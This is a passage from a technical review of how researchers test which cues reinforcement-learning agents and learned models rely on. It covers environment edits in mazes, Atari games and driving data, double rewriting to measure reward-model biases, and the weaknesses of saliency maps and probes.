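An edit in the middle of an episode can show where an agent keeps information. Déletang and colleagues built a maze with a wide corridor leading to a junction. A grass tile at the start meant the reward was at the left end, and a sand tile meant it was at the right. The agent could see only one square around itself, so it could no longer see the tile when it had to turn. They tested two agents, one with an internal memory that carries information from step to step and one without.

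Both agents nearly always found the reward and walked up the side of the corridor that matched the tile, so watching them would not show whether either used its position as a reminder. Déletang and colleagues therefore let the agent take three steps, pushed it towards the opposite wall, and let it continue. They estimated the probabilities below from 1000 runs with the push and 1000 without.

| | With memory | Without memory |
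|---|---|---|
| On the left side of the corridor, after grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| On the right side of the corridor, after sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Ends left, after grass | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Ends right, after sand | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Ends left, after grass and a push to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Ends right, after sand and a push to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The agent without memory had stored the cue in its position. When pushed, it went to the wrong end in 89% of runs after grass and in more than 99% after sand, as an agent that follows the nearest wall would. If the push had only made its choice random, it would have picked the correct end about half the time.

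Déletang and colleagues don't report pushing the agent while keeping it on its own side of the corridor, which would have been a natural sham edit. However, the direction of the errors largely makes up for this missing control.

For the agent with memory, the push was a cue-conflict test, because the agent's memory indicated one end and its position indicated the other. The agent followed its memory almost every time. It might still use its position if an experimenter erased its memory, so the result does not rule out position as a backup cue.

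### The opponent's paddle in *Pong*

The largest set of environment edits for game agents is HackAtari, which changes Atari games while they run. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues introduced it in *HackAtari* (2024) with 50 variations on 16 games. It had more than 224 variations on over 33 games when Blüml, Tatai and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025).

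The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory. The experimenter has to find the value that the game uses. *Pong*, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, but only one of them moves the paddle when overwritten. The game replaces the value in the other at the next step.

*Pong*'s computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle. To separate the two cues, Blüml and colleagues froze the opponent whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. An agent that relies on the ball should play as well as before, and perhaps better, because the opponent now starts each return from wherever it stopped.

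A *Pong* score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. The table gives average scores for agents trained with six different algorithms, for an agent that sees only the game's objects with the background masked out, and for people. The last column is the change in the player's margin over random play.

| Player | Original game | Opponent frozen | Change in margin |
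|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six ordinary agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA lost only three points, and the agent with object masks still won comfortably. All of them played the same frozen opponent, so training on *Pong* does not inevitably make an agent rely on the opponent's paddle.

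People played badly, which the percentages don't show. They scored −15.2 on the original game, so a three-point gain is a large share of their small margin over random play. With the opponent frozen, the DQN agent scored −15, about the same as people scored on the original game.

### People as a control for difficulty

If an agent's score falls after an edit, the game may simply have become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore mostly chose edits that simplified the game, such as stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game or removing enemies. They then tested with human players whether the edited games were easier.

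Each participant played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes, and then played an edited version for 15 minutes. The analysis includes 128 of the 160 participants and excludes those who did not finish, stopped playing or had technical problems.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the edit adds police cars, and more clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where it changes the maze. In *Freeway*, the road-crossing game, people's average rose from 17.7 to 35.8 when the cars stopped. The DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0, and the PPO agent's fell from 31 to about 8.

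Even IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Across a wider set of 32 edits to 17 games, every type of agent did worse overall. SCoBots, which use decision trees and a list of the objects on the screen, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%.

Some games were exceptions. IMPALA's score in *Freeway* rose from 33 to 35 when the cars stopped. In *Star Gunner*, freezing the flying enemies raised DQN's score from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000. Shifting the shields in *Space Invaders* by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314 but left PPO's almost unchanged.

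The human control has weaknesses too. People always played the edited version last, so extra practice may have raised their scores, or tiredness may have lowered them. They could also keep learning during the test, while the agents could not. Players read on one instruction screen that all the cars had stopped, information that no agent received. The study is good evidence that most of the edited games are no harder for people, but its measurements of how much people improved are less reliable.

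### Shortcut or unfamiliar input

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents pick the right actions for the wrong reasons. The human study addresses the objection that the edited games are harder, but an easier game can still look unlike anything in training. For example, a network trained on *Freeway* has seen only moving cars, while people already know what a stopped car is.

An agent can fail an easier version of a game because it depends on the right cue. Suppose it has learned to wait until a car has passed before crossing. If the cars stop moving, it may wait forever and score zero, even though its designers wanted it to watch the traffic.

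Other edits remove the agent's main source of points. In the original *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey and can punch monkeys on the way. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earned 4.5 times as many points as the rescue described in the game's manual. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The drop suggests that the agent had learned to fight monkeys instead of rescuing the joey, but it is not evidence that the agent misread the screen.

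One useful check is to train new agents on the edited game. Delfosse and colleagues did this with PPO, training each agent for 10 million frames:

| Game and edit | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on edit | Trained and tested on edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, opponent frozen | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| *Freeway*, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
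| *Kangaroo*, no hazards | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| *Donkey Kong*, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

The same kind of network can win *Pong* against the frozen opponent, so the difficulty of the edited game does not explain why the original agent failed. In *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong*, even agents trained on the easier version scored zero, probably because they never reached a reward by chance and had nothing to learn from. A score of zero in those games is not evidence of a shortcut. But this check tests only difficulty, and an agent trained on the original *Pong* could still fail because a frozen opponent is unfamiliar.

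A sham edit checks for the effect of unfamiliarity more directly, and two edits to *Breakout* are almost a test and its sham. Turning all the bricks red changes a large part of the screen, but the PPO agent's score rose from 391 to 413, so new colours don't always hurt it. Recolouring the small paddle and ball reduced its score to 4. That drop still has two possible explanations: the agent may depend on the original colours, or the recoloured ball may be harder to see in the shrunken greyscale image the agent receives. People, who played in colour, did slightly better after the same edit.

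The most informative check is whether the agent makes the particular mistake that the suspected shortcut predicts. In the floor-memory maze, the agent without memory did so by going to the wrong end. In *Pong*, an agent that follows the opponent should leave its own paddle near the height where the opponent froze, while an agent whose play was only disrupted by the change should miss in no consistent direction. Either behavior could produce a final score of −15, so the experimenter also needs to record the paddle's position.

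The experimenter could also make the edit less strange. The opponent's paddle sometimes lags behind the ball in ordinary play, so the experimenter could start from a saved frame, keep the ball fixed, shift the paddle up or down by amounts that occur in normal games, and compare the agent's next few moves. If the agent moves in the direction of the shift, unfamiliarity with the edited frame is unlikely to be the reason.

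The evidence that agents use a shortcut in *Pong* is still fairly strong. Delfosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which hiding the opponent also left agents unable to catch the ball. Hiding the opponent's paddle and freezing it make the screen unusual in different ways, but both remove the information its movement gives about the ball.

### Deleting road users from recorded traffic

Experimenters often have recordings of the real world but no simulator that could replay them faithfully after an edit. They can still edit a recording if it lists objects separately. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) did this in *Causal Agents* with driving data from Waymo, which develops self-driving cars. They tested models that predict the recording car's path from a map and the movements of surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

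The team asked five people to watch each scene and mark every road user that could affect the car's driving, including doubtful cases. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. On average, 13% of road users were relevant. The team then deleted road users by marking their data as missing at every time step, after checking that each model ignored data marked in this way.

The models propose six paths, and the error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Removing all the irrelevant road users raised the average error of one model, MultiPath++, only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But this average hides much larger changes, because the error fell in many scenes and rose in others. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, regardless of its direction:

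$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|e_i^{\text{edited}} - e_i^{\text{original}}\right|,$$

where $e_i$ is the error in scene $i$. For MultiPath++ this was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of its original error. Across all the models, the figure ranged from 25% to 38%.

The team compared four kinds of deletion, and the figures are averages over the models:

| Road users removed | Average change in error (m) |
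|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| As many irrelevant ones as there are relevant ones | 0.051 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |

The models respond more to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones, although the first two rows make them look almost unable to tell the two apart. The third row works as a sham edit because it removes the same number of road users as the first. With the numbers matched, removing relevant road users changed the error nearly three times as much as removing irrelevant ones. Much of the effect in the second row probably comes from emptying the scene.

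The match is imperfect because relevant road users were on average 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users, and the models generally reacted less when distant ones were removed. A better sham edit would remove irrelevant road users at similar distances.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons why deleting irrelevant road users changes the predictions. The models may have learned accidental patterns, such as a link between a full car park and a particular turn. Their training data may have included few such empty roads. The models may also use other vehicles to infer where the road goes, since some predictions broke the rules of the map once those vehicles were deleted. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training made one model less sensitive to such deletions, but this result fits the first two explanations equally, because the training discourages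 reliance on parked cars and adds emptier scenes to the training data.

Two features of the data limit the test. In a queue of five cars, the labellers had to mark only the car directly ahead, although braking by the first car would eventually affect the driver. A model that reacts when the front of the queue is removed may therefore be right. The recording also can't show what the driver would have done without a relevant road user, so the recorded path is no longer a reliable reference after the edit. Comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit avoids this second problem. Roelofs and colleagues did this by measuring how much the two sets of predicted paths overlap on the ground.

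### Rewriting text twice

Changing only one thing is harder in text because text has no separate list of objects to delete. An experimenter can ask a language model to change one attribute of a passage, such as its tone, but the model may also correct the spelling or shorten a sentence. When that happens, the rewrite is a fat-hand intervention, meaning that it changes more than the attribute being tested.

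*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a language model's answers and so guide its training. To measure how much an attribute affects the score, the method rewrites each text twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

In one test, they added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the score, so the true effect is close to zero. One review gave these results:

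| Version | Begins with a vowel | Spelling mistakes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$, which makes an opening vowel look harmful. The score rose because the language model had corrected the spelling without being told to. Comparing the two rewrites gives $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$.

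In general, let $W$ be 1 if a text $y$ has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite that sets the attribute to $w$, and let $R$ be the score. For a text that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

For a text that starts without the attribute, the estimate is $R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$. Averaging the estimates over all the texts gives its average effect.

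Reber and colleagues prove that this average is correct under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts,

$$R = R_{W,Z} + R_{\xi},$$

where $Z$ stands for features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for features that it may change, such as spelling. Both rewrites then contain the same side effects on average, so $R_\xi$ cancels in the subtraction and only the effect of $W$ remains.

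The first assumption fails if a language model lengthens reviews when it makes them positive and shortens them when it makes them negative, because the side effects then depend on the direction of the rewrite and will not cancel. The second fails if a reward model penalises spelling mistakes more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones. An experimenter can check for the first problem by comparing the length, spelling and layout of the two sets of rewrites.

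In the full spelling test, Reber and colleagues gradually increased the share of misspelled words. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly negative. So did a simple comparison of average scores for reviews with and without an opening vowel. A second test measured the effect of length on a classifier that judges whether a review is positive. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the researchers strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment. Two rewrites are therefore most useful when the side effects of rewriting change the score.

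The method also changed the results for widely used reward models. Researchers have often reported that such models favour long answers. Simple comparisons of average scores showed a large effect of length, but the estimates from two rewrites were much smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported bias may mostly come from the simpler method. One of the models, designed to correct several biases in another, including the preference for length, also showed a smaller improvement on length by the new measure.

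Rewriting about 25,000 film reviews twice cost roughly $60, so the second rewrite is usually affordable. The experimenter still has to read a sample of the rewrites, because the cancellation does not help if they fail to change the intended attribute. An instruction to make an answer "more helpful" might mainly add detail, and the experiment would then measure the effect of added detail.

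## Where saliency maps mislead, and what they are good for

An experimenter has to guess which cue to change before editing an environment, and a game screen or camera image offers many candidates. A saliency map can suggest one. It is a heat map that scores how strongly each part of the policy's input influences the output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use such maps on agents. The maps mislead readers who take a bright region to be the reason for an action.

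### Four ways to compute a map

A gradient map scores each pixel by the slope of an output with respect to that pixel, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. If $f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$, the scores are 3 and 0.5. The slope measures how fast the output would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount, not how much it would change if the object at that spot disappeared.

The slope can also be close to zero where an output has levelled off, even if the feature mattered a great deal on the way there. A variant called integrated gradients therefore adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $\bar x$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

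$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, object that following a gradient tends to lead to images that could never occur. They instead blur a small patch of the frame and measure how far the network's output moves:

$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac12 \left\lVert u(I_{1:t}) - u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2.$$

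Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to now, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, and $u$ is the list of raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities. Blurring an 80-by-80 frame at every fifth pixel across and down takes 256 blurred copies. A second map, computed the same way, shows the effect on the critic's prediction of future reward.

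The saliency score $S$ can be high even when the policy has not changed, because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. If a blur adds 2 to the raw scores of all four actions, then $S = \tfrac12(4 \times 2^2) = 8$, but every action is as likely as before.

The score can also be low for an object that matters, because the blur affects only the latest frame. When the map for a *Pong* agent showed little besides the agent's own paddle, Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent hardly needed to watch the ball, since the ball's path was predictable. But the agent had an internal memory, so it may have remembered where the ball was a frame earlier.

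Object maps are made by covering a whole object with the background colour and recording the change in a Q-value, the network's prediction of the return from taking a particular action. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls an object "good" if removing it lowers the prediction and "bad" if removing it raises the prediction. An object that raises the Q-values of all actions equally gets a high score without affecting which action the agent picks.

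Attention maps require an agent designed to produce them. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that has to query its view of the game through a narrow attention mechanism. The map shows the weight that the mechanism gives each location, so it records part of the agent's own computation, although later layers may not use the information that gets through.

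| Map | Question the score answers |
|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would the output change if this pixel changed slightly? |
| Perturbation | How far would the raw action scores move if this patch lost its detail in this frame? |
| Object | How much does this object add to the return the network predicts? |
| Attention | How much weight does the agent's attention mechanism give this location? |

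Methods that blur or cover one thing at a time can also miss redundant cues, as single ablations can. If a map of a *Pong* agent highlights the ball and both paddles, the experimenter still has to freeze the opponent to find out which of them the agent follows.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey and colleagues looked at how researchers use these maps by searching 90 papers that cited the main methods. In 11 of them they found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

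Two of the three experiments made simple edits to the game. Maps of a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent suggested that it had memorised positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside a path it knew from training, and the agent went past without eating it. In *Space Invaders*, an agent tended to shoot from the far left, which was effective against the usual triangular formation of ships. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In the third experiment, the researchers suspected that a *Seaquest* agent had not learned to surface for air, and further games showed that it mostly died of suffocation.

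Many of the other claims would be hard to test as written. One is that a *Seaquest* agent notices a diver but mistakes it for an enemy and shoots at it. The claim doesn't include a prediction of what the agent would do differently if it recognized the diver. An experimenter could make it testable by predicting, for instance, that the agent fires equally often at a diver and at an enemy in the same place.

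### A template for testable claims

Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims based on saliency maps: a set of objects is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

They tried it on a well-known claim about *Breakout*. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Saliency maps often show a bright patch at the tunnel, so people have inferred that the agent aims for it. In the template, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball there.

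If that is right, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when someone moves it. Atrey and colleagues tested this in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of every object. When they shifted the brick pattern sideways, the tunnel grew dimmer on the map if it moved left and brighter if it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not return. The brightness evidently depended on where the tunnel was, and the agent had probably not learned a general rule about tunnels.

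However, this experiment measured the saliency map, not the agent's behaviour. An agent could aim at tunnels wherever they are, even if its map is brighter on one side of the screen. Testing the last part of the claim would require recording where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel has moved.

### The score and the enemies in *Amidar*

*Amidar* is a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*. On the maps of an *Amidar* agent, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One possible reason is that the agent used the score to keep track of its route, since the game is deterministic. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

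- they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- they replaced it with a random number up to 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- they fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game;
- they started it at 3,000 and counted down.

The changes lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died earlier. Yet the brightness of the score on the saliency map changed over time almost as it did in unedited games. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, depending on the edit. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of the four correlations insignificant, but by their own figures three are significant. All four are weak, and even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Part of the correlation may come from the analysis, which set saliency to zero once an agent had died.

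The map was useful here because the agent's reward depended on the displayed score. But it did not show how the agent used the score or which changes would do the most harm. Some of the harm may also have occurred because the changed scores were unfamiliar to the agent, especially the one that began at 3,000 and ran backwards.

The last case study began with the impression that enemies became brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player. In 1000 frames of ordinary play, object saliency had no consistent relation to distance, with correlations from −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When the experimenters moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04, so distance had almost no effect on saliency.

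Perturbation maps gave a less clear result. In ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter on the maps when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. Under intervention, only one of the five correlations was statistically significant. Atrey and colleagues read this as no relationship, but their estimates under intervention are too imprecise to rule out correlations as weak as those in ordinary play.

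### Scores that have to add up

Some methods look more trustworthy because their scores satisfy mathematical rules. Completeness requires the scores of all features to add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over the baseline. Linearity requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both rules.

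Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores of this kind may give no information about what happens when a feature changes. You can see why in models with a single input, where completeness allows only one score, $f(x) - f(\bar x)$. The table gives two examples with $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0.

| Model | Score | Slope at $x = 1$ | Change in output when $x$ falls to 0.95 |
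|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(2\pi x)$ | 0 | $2\pi \approx 6.28$ | −0.31 |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sine curve rises, falls and returns to zero between the baseline and the input, so its changes cancel and the score is zero, even though the output is changing fast at $x = 1$. The second function rises until $x = 0.5$ and is flat after that, so its input gets full credit even though a small change to it has no effect.

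The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The possible models are flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

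Under these assumptions, a model can behave in any way near the input and still receive any score. One can build a model with a chosen score by keeping the function fixed near the input and changing it elsewhere until the difference from the baseline gives that score.

Suppose a user looks only at a feature's score and decides whether the model is sensitive to that feature. Let the sensitivity of this decision rule be the share of sensitive models it detects, and its specificity the share of insensitive models it correctly clears, each taken in the worst case. The theorem states that

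$$\text{sensitivity} \le 1 - \text{specificity}.$$

A user who ignores the score and flips a coin does equally well.

Trained networks might not be as bad as the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five data tables and three image sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, by up to a tenth of its range, whereas people usually read maps in terms of whole objects.

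The alternative they propose is to query the model repeatedly. The user sets the feature to many random values near its present one, runs the model each time, and checks whether the output moves. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of input. The test then never raises a false alarm. With $n$ queries, its chance of detecting a model whose output moves by $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$ is

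$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the ten pixels of a watermark would take roughly 20,000 queries. An experimenter who can move a few known objects in a simulator needs far fewer.

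### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map may look convincing without depending on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show that some maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any trained network. They proposed checking a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputing the map at each stage. If the map barely changes, it can't explain anything the network has learned.

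Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, so they passed the check. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when all the weights were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, soon bore no relation to the original signs.

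In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in an image of a handwritten number, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a problem with the weights check. The standard test images each contain one centred object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, and accurate maps of the two would then look alike. They designed tasks where the maps ought to differ, such as labelling images that contained both a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks guided backpropagation passed the check and highlighted the right object.

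A useless map can also pass the weights check. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that random noise gets an excellent result, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. They also explain why an accurate map should keep some of its features when the upper layers get new weights. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, new weights above them can't make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark on the map. When they blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the weights check.

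The results also vary with the type of input and network. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text. They also found that methods that multiply by the input, such as integrated gradients, copy the input's structure into the map regardless of the network's weights.

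In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the weights check on five perturbation methods. The blurring method from Greydanus and colleagues responded less to changes in the output layer than a similar method that covers patches. In another test, Huber and colleagues started with a fully obscured screen and uncovered the highest-scoring pixels first, reasoning that with a good map this should quickly restore the agent's original output. Each method's performance depended considerably on whether they measured the predicted value of the situation or the advantage of the chosen action over the others. A map that explains the predicted value well may therefore be a poor guide to why the agent chose its action.

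### Predicting a failure and then causing it

You can test whether saliency maps are useful by giving an agent a known shortcut. Greydanus and colleagues added pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the move a strong player would probably make, and trained agents on these altered frames. They report that saliency maps let non-experts detect when an agent was succeeding for the wrong reasons.

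A more demanding test is to use a map to predict a failure, and then try to cause it. Researchers did this with a *CoinRun* agent that failed only about one level in 200. They used integrated gradients to score how much each part of a middle layer contributed to the agent's prediction of success. They then grouped the results into a few patterns of activity, including one that appeared at buzzsaws, one at coins, and one at enemies moving left.

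If the agent uses the buzzsaw pattern to detect buzzsaws, without it the agent should run into them more often but otherwise play as before. The researchers edited the weights so that the next layer could no longer read the pattern. In a second copy of the agent, they did the same to the pattern for enemies moving left. They also ran the unedited agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

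| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Unedited agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made failures at buzzsaws 34 times as common and did not increase any other kind of failure. The other edit also caused some collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The map had therefore highlighted parts of the network that the agent used.

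In the bottom row, making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while removing the pattern raised it by about 12. The agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the map also missed.

Some scores were also hard to interpret because neighbouring parts of the same buzzsaw could have opposite signs. The researchers tentatively attribute this to correlated cues. Suppose the predicted chance of success should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two methods would give the same predictions but quite different maps.

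These scores concern the critic's prediction of success. The permeable-wall experiment by Langosco and colleagues showed that this prediction can depend on different cues than the agent's movements do. A bright coin on a saliency map of the critic is therefore weak evidence that the agent is heading for the coin.

The method also depended on varied training. When agents had trained on only 100 levels, two researchers could interpret between 4% and 53% of the patterns, depending on the researcher and the training run. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%.

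### Comparing maps between agents

A saliency method that favours edges or large objects will probably do so for every agent. If two agents get different maps for the same images, the difference is more likely to come from the agents than from the method. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use such comparisons to follow agents through training. At several points, they add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball or the bricks, over the same set of images.

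In *Breakout* agents trained with DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO, saliency shifted early in training from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle. The bricks' share later rose to about 60% of total saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

If these shares reflect dependence, recolouring the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents most. With the bricks recoloured, those agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. As a sham edit, Beylier and colleagues recoloured the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, an area with a similar number of pixels to the bricks, and none of the agents did noticeably worse.

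This is good evidence that the maps showed a real dependence in *Breakout*, but weaker evidence that brick saliency predicts fragility in general, because DQN and QR-DQN are closely related algorithms and may share other weaknesses.

Another experiment used a version of *Pong* with two balls, only one of which affected the reward. The maps still assigned some saliency to the other ball. When the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they usually chose the rewarded one but sometimes went for the other. Swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

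In an experiment with a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons, agents trained with fixed buttons had less saliency on the buttons than agents trained with moving ones. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the fixed-button agents had overfitted to the input giving the arm's position, which is enough when the buttons never move. The experiment did not settle this, because the moving task was also much harder, with an average score of −4.5 compared with 76.4 for the fixed task, and the difference in difficulty could have affected the maps. A direct test would be to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones and see whether it still reaches for the old places.

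To add up saliency by object, someone has to list the objects in advance, and the totals can miss relations such as the distance between two objects.

### Using a map to choose an edit

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behaviour, not for explaining it. Suppose the map for a warehouse robot is brightest on a strip of tape just before a turn. The experimenter can hypothesise that the robot has learned to recognise the tape and turns where it ends. To test this, the experimenter can move the tape, record where the robot turns, and repeat the trial with a sham edit, such as moving a similar strip elsewhere on the floor. Moving a few objects that are dark on the map is also worthwhile, because the robot may be using a cue that the map doesn't highlight.

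## Intervening inside the network

Editing an input or an environment can show that a cue affects the action, but not how that effect passes through the network. To find out whether the agent with internal memory in the floor-memory maze could fall back on its position as a cue, an experimenter would have to overwrite the agent's memory without changing the maze or the agent's position. In an internal intervention like this, the experimenter sets part of the network's activity to a chosen value and lets the later layers compute the action from it.

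Internal interventions also help when nobody can edit the input cleanly. For example, an experimenter may be able to change the activity that encodes a passage's tone without the side effects of rewriting the passage. However, that activity is hard to find and may encode other things as well. When a clean edit is possible and the only question is whether behaviour depends on the cue, editing the input is simpler and the result is easier to interpret.

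### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a cue from a weighted sum of a network's activity. Let $h$ be the list of activity values at one layer. For a cue with two values, the probe is

$$P(C = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The experimenter records $h$ in many situations where the cue's value is known, fits the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ to some of them, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. This procedure doesn't use the policy's actions, and early layers pass on much of the input whether or not later layers use it. A probe may therefore be perfectly accurate even when the cue has no effect on the policy's actions.

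Researchers trained probes to predict which of several goals an agent was pursuing in *Craftax*, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by *Minecraft*. The probes were accurate, but so were probes fitted to the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step obvious. When the researchers tried to steer the agent by adding the probes' weight vectors to its activity, it did not switch to other goals.

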